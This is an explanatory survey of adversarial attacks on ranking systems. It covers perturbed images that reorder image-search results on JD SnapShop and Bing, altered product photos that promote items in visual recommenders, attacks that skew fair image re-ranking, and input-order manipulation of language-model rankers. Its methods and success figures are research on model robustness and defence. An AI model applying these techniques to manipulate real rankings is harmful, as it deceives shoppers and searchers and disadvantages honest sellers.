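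Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, so a random target order matches the original list about eight times in 1,000 trials without any attack. The attack raised that rate roughly thirteenfold on one dataset and eightfold on the other, but it still failed to produce the full target order about nine times out of ten.

The successful trials needed far fewer queries than the limit, averaging 226 for Fashion-MNIST and 214 for Stanford Online Products. Most of the other trials presumably got stuck on a partly correct list, which would fit the small gains from extra queries in the earlier test.

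A 90% failure rate hinders some attackers more than others. It is a serious obstacle for someone who must get one exact order from one particular picture. But someone who plans to publish prepared pictures can discard the failures and use the rest. A seller who wants to overtake a single rival needs only one of the ten pairs to be in the right order. The experiments did not measure that easier attack separately, although the average scores show that most pairs ended up in the wanted order.

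### An attacker who cannot query the target

All these results require the attacker to see the target's own lists. An attacker who can't see them has to transfer perturbations from another model. The white-box perturbations for Fashion-MNIST, which had failed on second copies of the same networks, also failed on networks of a different design. Transferred perturbations scored at most 0.020, compared with 0.268 to 0.412 on the networks used to compute them.

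The closest comparison is the query-side attack in Zhou and colleagues' 2020 experiments, where transfer partly worked. The attack altered a picture of a handwritten digit to raise one item from the middle of the list. The item rose to between the top 6.3% and the top 20.5% on the network used to compute the change, depending on which network that was, but only to between the top 40.4% and the top 45.8% on other networks.

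The attack therefore lost much of its effect even with this simpler aim. Its perturbations were also about 19 times as strong as those in the order-attack test, so the two experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from the aim.

Computing a perturbation on several models at once might help. *Visual Inception* (2026) studies altered images that an attacker plants in a recommendation system's memory so that the system will retrieve them later. Perturbations computed on a group of substitute models succeeded in 71.3% of cases without querying the target, while an attack that made 1,000 queries and received a similarity score for each succeeded in 58.3%. The test with substitute models followed a separate protocol, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Getting an image retrieved is also a much looser goal than setting an order. Zhou and colleagues computed each perturbation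 on a single network, so their results don't show whether a group of networks would do better.

Another approach is to build a copy of the hidden model. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) collects ranking lists from the target and trains a second network to reproduce them, first in broad outline and then in detail for the top results. The attacker can then run a white-box attack on the copy. The attacker still has to query the target, but can do so before the attack and without using the picture that will be altered. The paper used the method to spoil search results in general. For an order attack, the copy would have to reproduce small differences in distance, and these varied even between two training runs of the same design.

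The failure of perturbations to transfer between models mainly protects systems that outsiders cannot search, because anyone can see the results of a public image search. It also means that each altered picture works against only one model. Adding products to the catalogue would not change the order of the chosen items, because an item's distance from the query does not depend on other items, but it could push some of the chosen items off the list. Retraining the model from new starting weights would probably make existing perturbations useless, but the attacker could look for new ones as long as the service kept answering queries.

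## Tests on live image search services

An attacker on a commercial service doesn't know which network the company runs, how it resizes or compresses an uploaded picture, or what else affects a product's score. For their 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues tried the order attack on SnapShop, the image search of the Chinese online retailer JD, and on Microsoft's Bing Visual Search. They accessed both through an API, which lets a program submit pictures and read the results.

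### One reordered list on JD SnapShop

By default, SnapShop returned the 50 products most similar to a picture, each with a similarity score. In their main example, Zhou and colleagues submitted a photograph of traditional Chinese clothing and aimed to reorder the first five results, products A to E, as A-E-D-C-B. The budget was 1/255, the smallest possible.

| Product | Score before | Score after | Change | Order among the five |
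|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7132 | 0.6960 | −0.0172 | 1st, still 1st |
| B | 0.6336 | 0.5724 | −0.0612 | 2nd, now 5th |
| C | 0.6079 | 0.5763 | −0.0316 | 3rd, now 4th |
| D | 0.5726 | 0.5827 | +0.0101 | 4th, now 3rd |
| E | 0.5700 | 0.5898 | +0.0198 | 5th, now 2nd |

The altered photograph produced exactly the order the researchers wanted. B lost nearly a tenth of its score, while D and E gained a little. C's final score was only 0.0039 higher than B's. A led the other products by a much larger margin, but the target order did not require any of them to overtake it. Finding the picture took 200 queries, which ran for about 170 seconds, mainly because the researchers' network connection was slow.

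However, the five products did not keep the first five places. Several sellers used the same photograph as product E, and Zhou and colleagues mention that one of these copies ranked seventh in the new list, with a score of 0.5728. B scored 0.5724 and the tenth item scored 0.5536, so B must have dropped from second place to eighth or ninth. It would still appear on a 50-item page, but at least three products outside the chosen set now ranked above it.

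Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the test harder by limiting the attack to the order of the list. An attacker who also used SnapShop's scores could detect small improvements that leave the order unchanged. Clients could also request more than 50 results from SnapShop, which would help an attacker track an item that had dropped off the default list. The test may therefore understate how vulnerable SnapShop was.

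### How much change each service tolerated

SnapShop reacted more strongly to small changes than the laboratory models did. Zhou and colleagues tried random perturbations of five strengths, with 50 attacks at each, and noted what happened to the five chosen products:

| Budget (ε) | Typical result on SnapShop |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | The first product seldom moved, and the others changed places slightly |
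| 2/255 | Nearly all five stayed in the top 50, and their order changed a lot |
| 4/255 | Between one and three stayed in the top 50 |
| 8/255 | One stayed, or none |
| 16/255 | Almost all disappeared |

τ_S counts every pair with a missing item as wrong, and at 16/255 it was close to its minimum of −1. In the laboratory, random search with the same budget still averaged a τ_S of 0.126 on Stanford Online Products with 50 results visible. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a large retailer's catalogue has many more products close to any given query, so the same shift in the embedding moves the query past more of them.

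Changes of 1/255 had less effect on Bing than on SnapShop, perhaps because Microsoft processed uploaded pictures differently, so Zhou and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255. Changes that large would have removed most of the chosen products from SnapShop's list. An attacker therefore has to find a suitable strength for each service, and the change that Bing required is easier to see.

### Average results on the two services

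The clothing photograph is a chosen example, and it had twice as many queries as the attacks in the larger test. For that test, Zhou and colleagues used random photographs from Stanford Online Products, random target orders and at most 100 queries per attack. The table gives the resulting τ_S:

| Service and budget | Items (k) | Trials | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
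| JD, 1/255 | 5 | 204 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.373 | −0.600 to 1.000 |
| JD, 1/255 | 10 | 200 | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.245 | −0.511 to 0.822 |
| JD, 1/255 | 25 | 153 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.137 | −0.346 to 0.346 |
| Bing, 8/255 | 5 | 105 | 0.452 | 0.600 | 0.379 | −0.400 to 1.000 |
| Bing, 8/255 | 10 | 95 | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.217 | −0.378 to 0.733 |
| Bing, 8/255 | 25 | 93 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.141 | −0.406 to 0.360 |

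With five items, the attack put about 70% of pairs in the wanted order on JD and 73% on Bing, compared with 50% expected by chance. At least one trial on each service got the highest score of 1, which means it produced the complete order, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many did. With ten items, no trial produced the complete order, and the best one, on JD, had 41 of the 45 pairs right.

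The attack had almost no effect on 25 items. JD's average score of 0.039 corresponds to 52% of pairs in the intended order, and Bing's average is indistinguishable from chance. Laboratory attacks on 25 items, with 50 visible results and the same search method, reached about 0.13 on Stanford Online Products at small budgets, but they had 1,000 queries each. The smaller number of queries on the live services may explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain why attacks on five items did better there than in the laboratory, where the same method scored between 0.24 and 0.30.

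Results varied widely between trials. For five items on JD, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average, was almost as large as the average. Much of this variation probably comes from the random target orders, since some resemble the original list and others nearly reverse it. For five items, this alone gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.41 before any attack. The attack raised the average τ but lowered the standard deviation only slightly, to 0.373 on JD and 0.379 on Bing.

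A low final score is also hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues do not list each trial's starting score. A trial that ended at −0.6 may have started at −1 and improved, or several items may have dropped out of the list.

The samples were small because JD allowed each free account only 500 queries a day. At 100 queries each, the 557 attacks on JD would have taken one account about 111 days. Even so, there were enough trials to show that the attack worked on five items. The 95% ranges for sampling error are roughly 0.34 to 0.44 for JD and 0.38 to 0.52 for Bing. Because these ranges overlap and the query budgets differed, the figures are not enough to conclude that Bing was easier to attack.

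All these averages come from queries that used eBay product photographs, which may not have a close match in JD's catalogue. Zhou and colleagues did not separately test the attack on a retailer's own product photographs.

### Items that vanished and items with equal scores

Zhou and colleagues also published examples of failure on SnapShop. In two of them, a search for white shoes and a search for a vase, the first product disappeared from the top 50. The five shoes had started with scores between 0.8603 and 0.8659, and the four that remained scored between 0.8603 and 0.8689. Close scores make products easy to reorder, but they also make it easier for one to drop out of the results. If dozens of other shoes had scores in the same narrow range, even a small decrease in score could have pushed the first pair off the list.

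Another problem was that some products had identical scores, and Zhou and colleagues say the attack cannot change the order of tied products. In the results for a machine-learning textbook, the products in 5th to 7th place were tied, as were those in 22nd to 50th place. For a deep-learning textbook, the products in 27th to 50th place were tied. Several sellers may have used the same photograph, which would give their products the same embedding and therefore the same distance from any query. This can't be the whole explanation, because SnapShop gave different scores to the copies of product E's photograph. The company may have combined several pictures of each product, or used text as well.

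None of the ties that Zhou and colleagues list includes two products from the top five, so they would not have affected an attack on the first five results. They matter more to sellers further down the page. Two shops selling the same textbook with the same cover photograph compete directly for position, but altering the query may not separate their listings.

### Why spoiling a search is easier than ordering it

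Researchers had already attacked live image search with a simpler aim: to make good results disappear. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, a 2019 conference paper, includes a test on Google Images. The researchers computed a single perturbation in advance and added it to 100 random photographs from two collections of Oxford and Paris landmark pictures. On average, 62.85% of the images Google returned for the clean photograph were missing from the results for the altered one. Google's suggested keyword could also change, in one case from "monochrome" to "tree".

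The paper does not report how many results random noise of the same strength would have changed, so part of the 62.85% may reflect ordinary instability in the search. But the test did not need a separate search for each photograph. Order attacks did not have similar success with perturbations computed on another model.

The attack in *QAIR* (2021) adapted each perturbation to the target. *QAIR* tested it on Bing Visual Search with 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It succeeded in 98% of cases, with an average of 33 queries, where success meant that none of the original top results remained among the new ones. To choose promising changes, the method uses a copy of the target model trained on the target's results. Building the copy takes 1,111 queries, but the same copy works for every photograph, so this adds only about one query per photograph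 in a test of 1,000.

The 98% and the average τ_S of 0.452 on Bing can't be compared directly, because they measure different things and the two teams used different pictures. But an order attack is still clearly harder than spoiling a search. To spoil a search, the attacker can move the query's embedding in almost any direction, as long as it ends up far enough from where it started. An order attack has to move the embedding to a particular small region without leaving the neighbourhood. A larger change therefore usually helps to spoil a search but can ruin an order attack. On SnapShop, random changes of 16/255 removed almost all of the first five products, so the attacker hardly needed a method for choosing the changes.

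Spoiling gets harder when the catalogue has many good matches. *QAIR* lists this as a limitation, and its laboratory results are consistent with it. The attack cleared the top 16 results in about 90% of cases on Stanford Online Products, which has around five photographs of each product, and needed 35 queries on average. On a collection of bird photographs with about 59 images per species, it succeeded in 69% of cases and needed 93 queries. The datasets differ in other ways too, but an attacker has to move the query image further when a larger group of similar images surrounds it.

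Users are also much more likely to notice a spoiled search than a reordered one. Someone who submits a picture of a museum and gets pictures of trees can see at once that something is wrong, and may try another photograph or service. In the SnapShop clothing example, all five original products were still on the page, so a shopper who had never seen the original order would have no obvious reason to doubt the new one.

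### Getting the altered picture into someone else's search

In all of these tests, the researchers submitted the altered pictures themselves. A seller gains nothing from reordering the results of their own searches, so a real attacker has to get a shopper to search with the altered picture. Zhou and colleagues imagine doing this through a promotional website. Product A is the best seller, and B and C are less popular rivals whose makers pay the attacker, with C's maker paying more. The website appears to advertise A, but the attacker has altered its photographs of the product. A shopper who clicks on one starts an image search with that photograph and sees C first, then B, then A.

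The query limit is less of an obstacle in this scenario because the attacker can prepare pictures over several days, and one successful picture could then serve every visitor to the website. Zhou and colleagues leave open how the attacker would attract visitors, mentioning phishing and intercepted requests as possibilities outside the scope of their work.

Zhou and colleagues did not test this scenario, which would require more than their main example achieved. In that example, which used a clothing photograph, A stayed in first place, but the website in the scenario would have to move A behind both rivals. A would also start from a strong position, because the query is a photograph of A itself. With changes of 1/255, the first product on SnapShop seldom moved. Zhou and colleagues say that changes of 2/255 work better for orders that move the first product, and they show one example with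 a red coat. The first product's score in that example seems to have fallen from 0.7551 to 0.6748, below another product at 0.6921, but the final order is uncertain because the appendix lists only four of the five new scores.

The perturbation also has to keep working after the image passes from the website to the search service. Zhou and colleagues argue that the attacker's search for a perturbation should cope with compression and resizing. This is reasonable when the service does the processing, because it affects every version the attacker tries. But a shopper's browser or phone may change the image further, for instance when the shopper takes a screenshot or crops the picture, and the attacker cannot correct for those changes afterwards. A perturbation of one step per pixel value leaves little margin, and in the clothing example a shift of 0.0039 between two scores would have been enough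 to undo part of the order.

A more basic objection to the scenario is that the attacker has simpler options. Someone who controls a website that shoppers visit could advertise product C or link to it, and someone who can intercept a search request could replace the whole photograph. The order attack has one advantage over these methods: the ranking appears to come from a shop the customer already trusts. Whether that is worth the extra effort depends on how many shoppers search with pictures they find on other websites, and the tests provide no evidence on this.

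### The tested services since 2021

The Bing interface that Zhou and colleagues tested no longer exists. Microsoft announced on 12 May 2025 that it would shut down its Bing Search APIs on 11 August, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025). Microsoft's product page, *Bing Search API*, lists Bing Visual Search among them. Microsoft's February 2026 notice to customers, *SharePoint Pages* (2026), confirms that the company had retired the underlying search API.

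Some access may have continued. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) mentions reports that larger customers, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo, would be unaffected. The closure also concerned the interface for developers, whereas *QAIR* names Bing's public visual search website as its target. Microsoft directed developers to a search function in its Azure AI Agents product instead. Thurrott noted that the company had said little about the decision, and nothing in these announcements connects it to attacks on rankings.

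It is unclear whether JD still offers the SnapShop API in the form that Zhou and colleagues used. Their paper mentions no contact with JD or Microsoft, so it is also unclear whether either company learned of the tests or changed its service as a result. Some people at Alibaba, a JD competitor that owns the shopping site Taobao, knew about the weakness, because two of the paper's seven authors and five of *QAIR*'s eight authors worked there.

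The order test results for Bing and JD SnapShop describe those services as they were in or before 2021, and the Google Images result is at least two years older. Other researchers could repeat the Bing order test through the same public interface only until August 2025. A new test on SnapShop would run on a different catalogue and perhaps a different model. Zhou and colleagues warned that the results for their example pictures might change even during peer review, as sellers withdrew products and JD updated its ranking.

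## Altered product photos and altered image collections

Altering a product photo is more direct for a seller than altering a shopper's query, because marketplaces such as Amazon let sellers upload their own photos. If the photo affects the product's position, one alteration may change the results for every shopper. A website that publishes many images has a similar opportunity when an image search engine indexes them.

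### How a photo enters a recommendation

A recommender orders products for a user who may not have searched for anything. It predicts a score for each product and lists the highest scores first. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, give the formula for VBPR, a well-known recommender that uses product photos:

score = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u · γ_i + θ_u · (E f_i)

Here u is the user and i is the product. The terms α and β_u are the same for every product on a user's list, so they do not affect the order. β_i reflects the product's general popularity. γ_u and γ_i are lists of numbers that the model learns from past purchases and clicks. Multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results gives a high value when the product suits the user's habits.

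The last term comes from the photo. The recommender passes the photo through an image network, usually one that someone else has trained on millions of pictures, and takes from one of the last layers a list of numbers, f_i, that describes what the photo looks like. The matrix E, which the recommender learns, picks out the features that matter for recommendations, and θ_u records the user's visual tastes.

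A seller can change f_i by changing the product's photo, but cannot change its purchase history. Suppose an established shoe scores 2.5 for some user, with 2.0 from past purchases and 0.5 from its photo. A new shoe has no purchases and gets 0.8 from its photo. If the seller alters the photo so that it contributes 2.6, the new shoe ranks above the established one.

### Raising a product without seeing the model

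Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, worked out how a seller might find such a photo without access to the recommender. Their method exploits the fact that the image network is often a standard public one. The attacker can run a copy, so only the stage that turns the network's 2,048 features into a score stays hidden.

To learn about the hidden stage, the attacker uploads several slightly different versions of the photo, computes each version's features on the copy, and reads its new score from the recommender. Comparing the changes in features with the changes in score gives an estimate of how much each feature affects the score. The attacker can then calculate which pixel changes would raise the score, change each pixel value by at most one step out of 255, and repeat the process with the new photo.

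An exact estimate would take 2,048 versions per step. Cohen and colleagues used 32 in their main test and chose the smallest set of feature weights that fitted the observations. This approach also worked better, because an attack that used all 2,048 versions overfitted to those particular versions and failed.

If a site shows only a ranking, the attacker takes the product's position r among N products and uses 1 − r/N as a rough stand-in for its score. The attack uses only the direction of each pixel change, so an error in scale does not affect it. To see a particular customer's ranking, the attacker opens a new account and gives it the same purchase history.

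Cohen and colleagues simulated all this offline, using Amazon data with 455,412 clothing products and 224,852 electronics products. They picked 100 random pairs of a user and a product, and tried to get each product into that user's top 20, where a random product almost never starts. Each attack had 20 steps of 32 versions, or 640 photo uploads. The table shows how often it succeeded against VBPR:

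| What the attacker can see | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 91% | 60% |
| The product's score | 58% | 27% |
| The product's position in the full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| The top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker saw positions instead of scores. The 50% for electronics is odd, because the attacker who saw only the top 1% did almost twice as well as the one who saw everything. Cohen and colleagues do not explain the gap, which is too large to put down to chance with 100 pairs. Even the top 1% contains more than 2,200 electronics products, far more than most shoppers would scroll through.

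The attack worked even on electronics, where adding photos improved the recommender's accuracy measure by only 2%, compared with 23% for clothing. The changes had to be targeted. When Cohen and colleagues replaced a product's photo with that of the most popular item in its category, the product rose by thousands of places on average but almost never reached the top.

Two practical obstacles remain. After 20 steps, a pixel value may have changed by up to 20/255, more than the 16/255 that Zhou and colleagues call relatively visible. Cohen and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because noise began to show in the white backgrounds of product photos with further steps. A marketplace would also have to accept hundreds of replacement photos for one product and update its ranking after each. A smaller version of the attack, with 15 steps of 16 versions, still needed 240 uploads to succeed about half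 the time on clothing.

### New products with no sales history

Liu and Larson focused on products that nobody has bought or clicked on yet. The model has no data to learn β_i and γ_i for such a product, so its position depends largely on its photo. New products are also harder to protect. A marketplace could forbid sellers to change a photo once a product has started to sell, but it has to let them upload the first one.

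Liu and Larson's offline tests copied the two-stage design that large sites use. A first model selects 1,000 products that suit a user's past behaviour. The site then adds the new product to give it a chance of finding buyers, and a second model, which uses photos, orders the whole set. The new product therefore competes with products the user already tends to like. Liu and Larson ran the tests on men's clothing data from Amazon and on data from Tradesy.com, a site for second-hand fashion. Each dataset had about 34,000 users, and they set aside 1,000 new products in each.

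The study compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An insider knows every user's tastes and looks for the photo with the highest total score across all users. An expert has access only to the image network, so they choose a popular product, such as a pair of Levi's 501 jeans, and alter the new product's photo until its features resemble those of the jeans. An attacker with no technical knowledge pastes a picture of the jeans into the photo, with a caption suggesting that the two products go well together.

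Averaged across three recommenders, a new product with an ordinary photo reached the top five for 35 users. After the insider attack, it reached the top five for more than 20,000. This is an upper limit, because a seller would need the company's own data to achieve it. The pasted picture had a much smaller effect, but in one of the Amazon tests it still put new products in the top five for 582 users, or 1.7%. Shoppers can see the pasted picture, and a marketplace could easily mistake it for ordinary advertising.

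Earlier attacks altered a photo so that the image network would put the product in the wrong category. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) points out that a wrong category does not directly change a product's position. The expert instead changes the features that the ranking uses, but the result depends on which popular product they copy. On Tradesy, Liu and Larson copied a grey coat that had the most interactions in the data but seldom appeared in users' top fives, so resembling it helped little.

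The insider and expert attacks allowed changes of up to 32/255, which a careful viewer could notice. Liu and Larson defend this limit by arguing that no large marketplace can check every photo by hand. They also report that the attack does not depend on highly noticeable changes.

### Using customers' purchases to shape a photo

An outsider does not know users' tastes but might infer them from purchases. In *AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has the real purchase histories of 10% of users but no access to the recommender or its image network. The attack adds no fake accounts or purchases to the system. Ling and colleagues assume the attacker already has these histories, although a seller would probably find them hard to obtain.

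The attack builds a numerical profile of users' preferences from the histories and the photos of the products in them. A small network converts this profile into a change to the photo. A diffusion model, which generates images from noise, then redraws the photo with that change. During training, the small network learns to make changes that fit the photo to the profile but keep it similar to the original.

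Ling and colleagues ran offline tests on the same Amazon and Tradesy data and tried to promote the ten products with the fewest interactions. On Amazon data with VBPR, their attack put these products in the top five for an average of 2.05% of users, or about 700 people. The figure for a rival attack that copies the visual style of popular products was 0.24%. In the other five combinations of recommender and dataset, their attack stayed below 1%, although it usually outperformed its rivals.

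They also tested Liu and Larson's insider attack in a black-box setting. On Amazon data with VBPR, it reached only 0.12% of users, or about 40 people, which is close to the 35 that Liu and Larson measured with ordinary photos. The products and set-ups differ, but the result suggests that the insider attack is effective mostly because of inside knowledge.

*AUV-Fusion* does not report how often the ten products reached the top five with their original photos, so the attack's benefit is hard to judge. Without the change based on users' preferences, the products with redrawn photos still reached the top five for 0.82% of users, more than with any rival attack. Redrawing a photo may by itself raise a product's rank, or the rival attacks may have done worse than the original photos.

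The redrawn photos were hard for people to spot. Ling and colleagues showed 100 volunteers pairs of photos for five seconds each and asked them to pick the original. The volunteers found this harder with *AUV-Fusion* than with the other attacks. A platform could also check photos automatically, for example with the kind of detection that *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes.

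### Why one photo cannot set a complete order

All these attacks aim to raise a product's rank, which is easier than putting products in a chosen order. Cohen and colleagues note that altering one product's photo leaves every other product's score unchanged. The other products therefore keep their order relative to each other.

If five products rank in the order A-B-C-D-E, someone who controls only E's photo can move E but can't reorder the other four, so they can produce at most five of the 120 possible orders. If the target is A-E-D-C-B, the best result is A-E-B-C-D, which raises Kendall's τ with the target from −0.2 to 0.4. Producing the complete order would take changes to at least three of the five photos, which may belong to competing sellers. Many sellers would not need the complete order, though, because moving E alone already puts it ahead of B, C and D.

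The same photo also has to raise the product's score for many users, whose tastes differ. Suppose E f_i for a product is (0.2, 0.4), and two users have tastes θ of (2, 1) and (−1, 2). The photo contributes 0.8 to the first user's score and 0.6 to the second's. Altering the photo so that E f_i becomes (0.7, 0.4) changes these contributions to 1.8 and 0.1, which raises the first user's score but lowers the second's. Altering it so that E f_i becomes (0.2, 0.9) gives 1.3 and 1.6, which raises both scores, but the first user's gain is half as large as with the first change.

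Cohen and colleagues tried to promote a product to everyone by creating 200 accounts with one random purchase each and altering the product's photo for each account in turn. Every change that helped one account hurt many others. The attack worked only after they concentrated on accounts for which the product already scored fairly high. With only the top 1% of the ranking visible, the product then reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of users. Targeting people who had all bought the same item worked better, presumably because their tastes are more alike.

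### One image for several queries

Search has the same difficulty, with queries in place of users. In their 2020 experiments, Zhou and colleagues used full access to the model to alter one catalogue image, then tested it against one, two, five or ten queries at once. The next table gives the image's average position as a percentage of the whole list, from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom. The budget was 0.1 (about 26/255) for Fashion-MNIST and 0.01 (about 3/255) for Stanford Online Products.

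| Number of queries | Fashion-MNIST: raising | Stanford Online Products: raising | Fashion-MNIST: lowering | Stanford Online Products: lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 50% | 50% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 0.8% | 86.7% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 17.3% | 2.0% | 86.3% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 2.6% | 86.3% | 99.3% |

Raising an image got much harder on Fashion-MNIST as the number of queries grew, and tripling the perturbation budget to 0.3 improved the position for ten queries only from 22.7% to 21.5%. On Stanford Online Products, a position of 2.6% would put the image around 260th in a catalogue of 10,000, too low for a page of 50 results, even though the loss looks small.

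A simple calculation suggests why the datasets differ. Suppose ten queries have embeddings of length one, all at right angles to each other. An image equally distant from all ten is 1.17 from each, while an unrelated item is typically about 1.41 away. The image therefore ranks above unrelated items for every query but below close matches, which may make up a tenth of the catalogue on Fashion-MNIST but only a handful of photographs on Stanford Online Products.

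Lowering an image's rank hardly got harder, but that test used different queries. Zhou and colleagues picked queries for which the image already ranked near the top, so the queries probably lay close to the image and to each other. Moving the image away from one query would then move it away from all of them. Sellers have little use for this attack, since they would have to alter a competitor's photo.

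Zhou and colleagues also tried to find one perturbation that would raise any image. On handwritten digits, it lifted images from the middle of the list to an average of 18.1% of the way down for a single query, and it worked almost as well on images not used to compute it. Perturbations computed separately for each image lifted them to 2.1%. A seller with a large catalogue could save effort by using one perturbation for every photo, but would lose much of the effect.

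### How fair image search balances its results

The recommenders above score each product separately. Other systems choose each result partly by comparing it with the rest, so altering some images can also change the ranking of unaltered ones. These systems include vision-language models that process several photos together and image search designed to represent demographic groups fairly.

Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) built and attacked a search engine of the second kind in *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. The user types a phrase such as "tennis player", and a retrieval model finds matching images and scores each for relevance. In their collection, sorting by this score alone produced lists full of light-skinned men.

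A second program, called a re-ranker, then changes the order. Ghosh and colleagues used one that the e-commerce company Shopify developed. It fills the list one place at a time, selecting relevant images of people unlike those already listed. It has no labels for skin tone or gender and measures similarity from the images' embeddings. A perturbation that moves an embedding can therefore change which group a person seems to belong to.

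The attacker in Ghosh and colleagues' study runs a website whose images the search engine collects, but knows nothing about the retrieval model, the re-ranker or the other images in the index. The researchers trained a network to alter images so that public race and gender classifiers would misclassify the people in them. Once trained, the network can alter any number of images, changing each pixel value by at most 10/255.

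Suppose 30 images match a query. Twenty show light-skinned people, ten show dark-skinned people, and the images of light-skinned people have higher relevance scores. A re-ranker that aims for proportional shares would put four images of light-skinned people and two of dark-skinned people in the top six. Assigning images to the wrong groups can upset this balance.

If the attacker makes half of the dark-skinned people look light-skinned to the re-ranker, it counts only five dark-skinned people among the 30 and gives them one place. If the attacker instead makes half of the light-skinned people look dark-skinned, the re-ranker counts 20 dark-skinned people and gives them four places. Those places go to the most relevant people it counts as dark-skinned, who are really light-skinned, so the majority gains in both cases. Ghosh and colleagues trained four versions of the attack with different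 source and target groups, and all of them favoured light-skinned men. They found no way to use the attack to favour a minority.

Relevance can stay high because the re-ranker chooses only among images that already match the query, so a search for tennis players still returns tennis players. The attack mostly undoes changes the re-ranker made to balance the results, so the list may even move back towards the order of the relevance scores.

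### The measured effect on balance and relevance

Ghosh and colleagues ran all their tests offline, using 8,692 images from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Each image shows one person and has labels for skin tone and perceived gender. Light-skinned men appear in 5,216 of them and dark-skinned women in only 226. The three queries, "Tennis Player", "Person eating Pizza" and "Person at table", returned 131, 75 and 124 images. For each query, the researchers altered 20%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the matching images.

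They measured each group's share of the top results and how much attention the group would receive. Their attention model gives the first result 36% of attention, the second 23% and the tenth less than 1%, so a small change in rank near the top can greatly change how much attention a result gets. To measure the harm, they subtracted the percentage change for the worst-affected other group from the percentage change for light-skinned men. If light-skinned men gained 10% and dark-skinned men lost 20%, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

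The gap in attention was about 30 points when 20% of the matching images were altered, which would be only 15 images for the pizza query. When all the matching images were altered, the gap exceeded 50 points at some list lengths. A standard measure of relevance never changed by more than 0.7%.

These figures probably overstate the harm somewhat. The comparison always uses the group that did worst, so even random reshuffling would tend to produce a gap. Some groups are also so small that moving one image can change the attention they receive by a large percentage. Ghosh and colleagues do not report a test with random noise of the same strength, which would show how much of the gap comes from these effects.

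The attack worked with three image networks inside the re-ranker, although the researchers had not trained it on any of them. Order attacks on queries did not transfer like this, probably because they depend on small differences in distance. In this attack, a perturbation only has to make a person look more like a member of another group, and the attacker can alter many images without needing every one to work.

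The attacks had the most effect on the tennis query, because it had the largest difference in relevance scores between light-skinned and dark-skinned people. They affected attention least for the pizza query, the only one where people from minority groups had higher relevance scores and so depended less on the re-ranker to reach the top.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a re-ranker that LinkedIn uses when recruiters search for job candidates. The re-ranker requires a demographic label for each person, and the researchers supplied labels that software had guessed. The guesses were so inaccurate that the results were unfair before any attack, and altering the images made them no worse. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the re-ranker would respond to altered images with accurate labels.

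## Ranking by language models and vision-language models

Most of the rankers described so far score each item separately and then sort the items by score. Researchers have also attacked a newer kind of ranker, a language model that receives several items in one input and orders them. A vision-language model does the same with photographs and text.

### How a language-model ranker orders items

A service that ranks with a language model usually first picks a short list of candidates using a method that takes less compute. It then puts their descriptions into a single input with the query or the user's history, and the model either scores every item or writes out a ranked list. Because the model processes the descriptions together, one product's position can depend on the text of another product's description.

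A language model's ranking of items A and B can also depend on which comes first in the input. Most language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and process each token using only the tokens before it. If the input lists A, B and C in that order, the model processes A without any information about B or C, but it processes C using information about both. The model also encodes how far apart the tokens are. Shuffling the items changes which tokens come before each item and how far apart they are, even though the items stay the same. A distance-based ranker doesn't have this weakness, because sorting three distances gives the same result whichever one the system computes first.

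A language model can avoid the problem by scoring each item in a separate input, but it then cannot compare the items directly.

### Changing the input order and nothing else

Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, measured what an attacker can gain from this dependence without altering any item. Their main ranker was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model they trained further for ranking. In each test, it received a user's 20 most recent films and a list of 25 candidate films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. It scored each candidate by the probability of the words in its entry, given the text before them.

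The attacker picks a target film in which the user has no recorded later interest. The attacker then submits the same 25 films in up to 50 random orders and keeps the order that ranks the target highest. The gain is the difference between the target's average position over the 50 orders and its best position. If a film averages 10th place and reaches 7th at best, the gain is three places.

Across 300 targets, the average gain was 3.34 places. The best order put 27.3% of targets in the top five, but more than half of these already had an average position there. The attack moved the rest, 12.0% of all targets, into the top five from a lower average position.

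The best of 50 results is always better than the average if the results vary, so these figures need a comparison. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a ranker designed to ignore input position. This ranker gives all candidates the same position numbers and prevents their order from affecting how they influence each other. The gain shrank to 0.22 places. Targets still reached the top five in 15.7% of cases, but the average rank of each of those targets was already in the top five.

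The effect of position was also partly predictable. When the researchers moved a target film through all 25 input positions and kept the other films in order, it ranked best when placed in the early middle of the list and worse when placed first or at the end. Its rank differed by an average of 3.09 places between the best and worst positions, compared with 0.06 for the position-independent ranker. In a separate test, moving a target to a favourable position raised it by 1.86 places, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description raised it by 0.33. The genre change was a simple edit, not an optimised attack on the text.

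Input order mattered much more for Amazon products than for films. The next table shows how often the attack brought a target into the top five, and how well the rankings from different random input orders agreed with each other:

| Dataset | Targets newly in the top five | Kendall's τ between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 12.0% | 0.845 |
| Amazon Fashion | 29.7% | 0.661 |
| Amazon Books | 48.0% | 0.563 |

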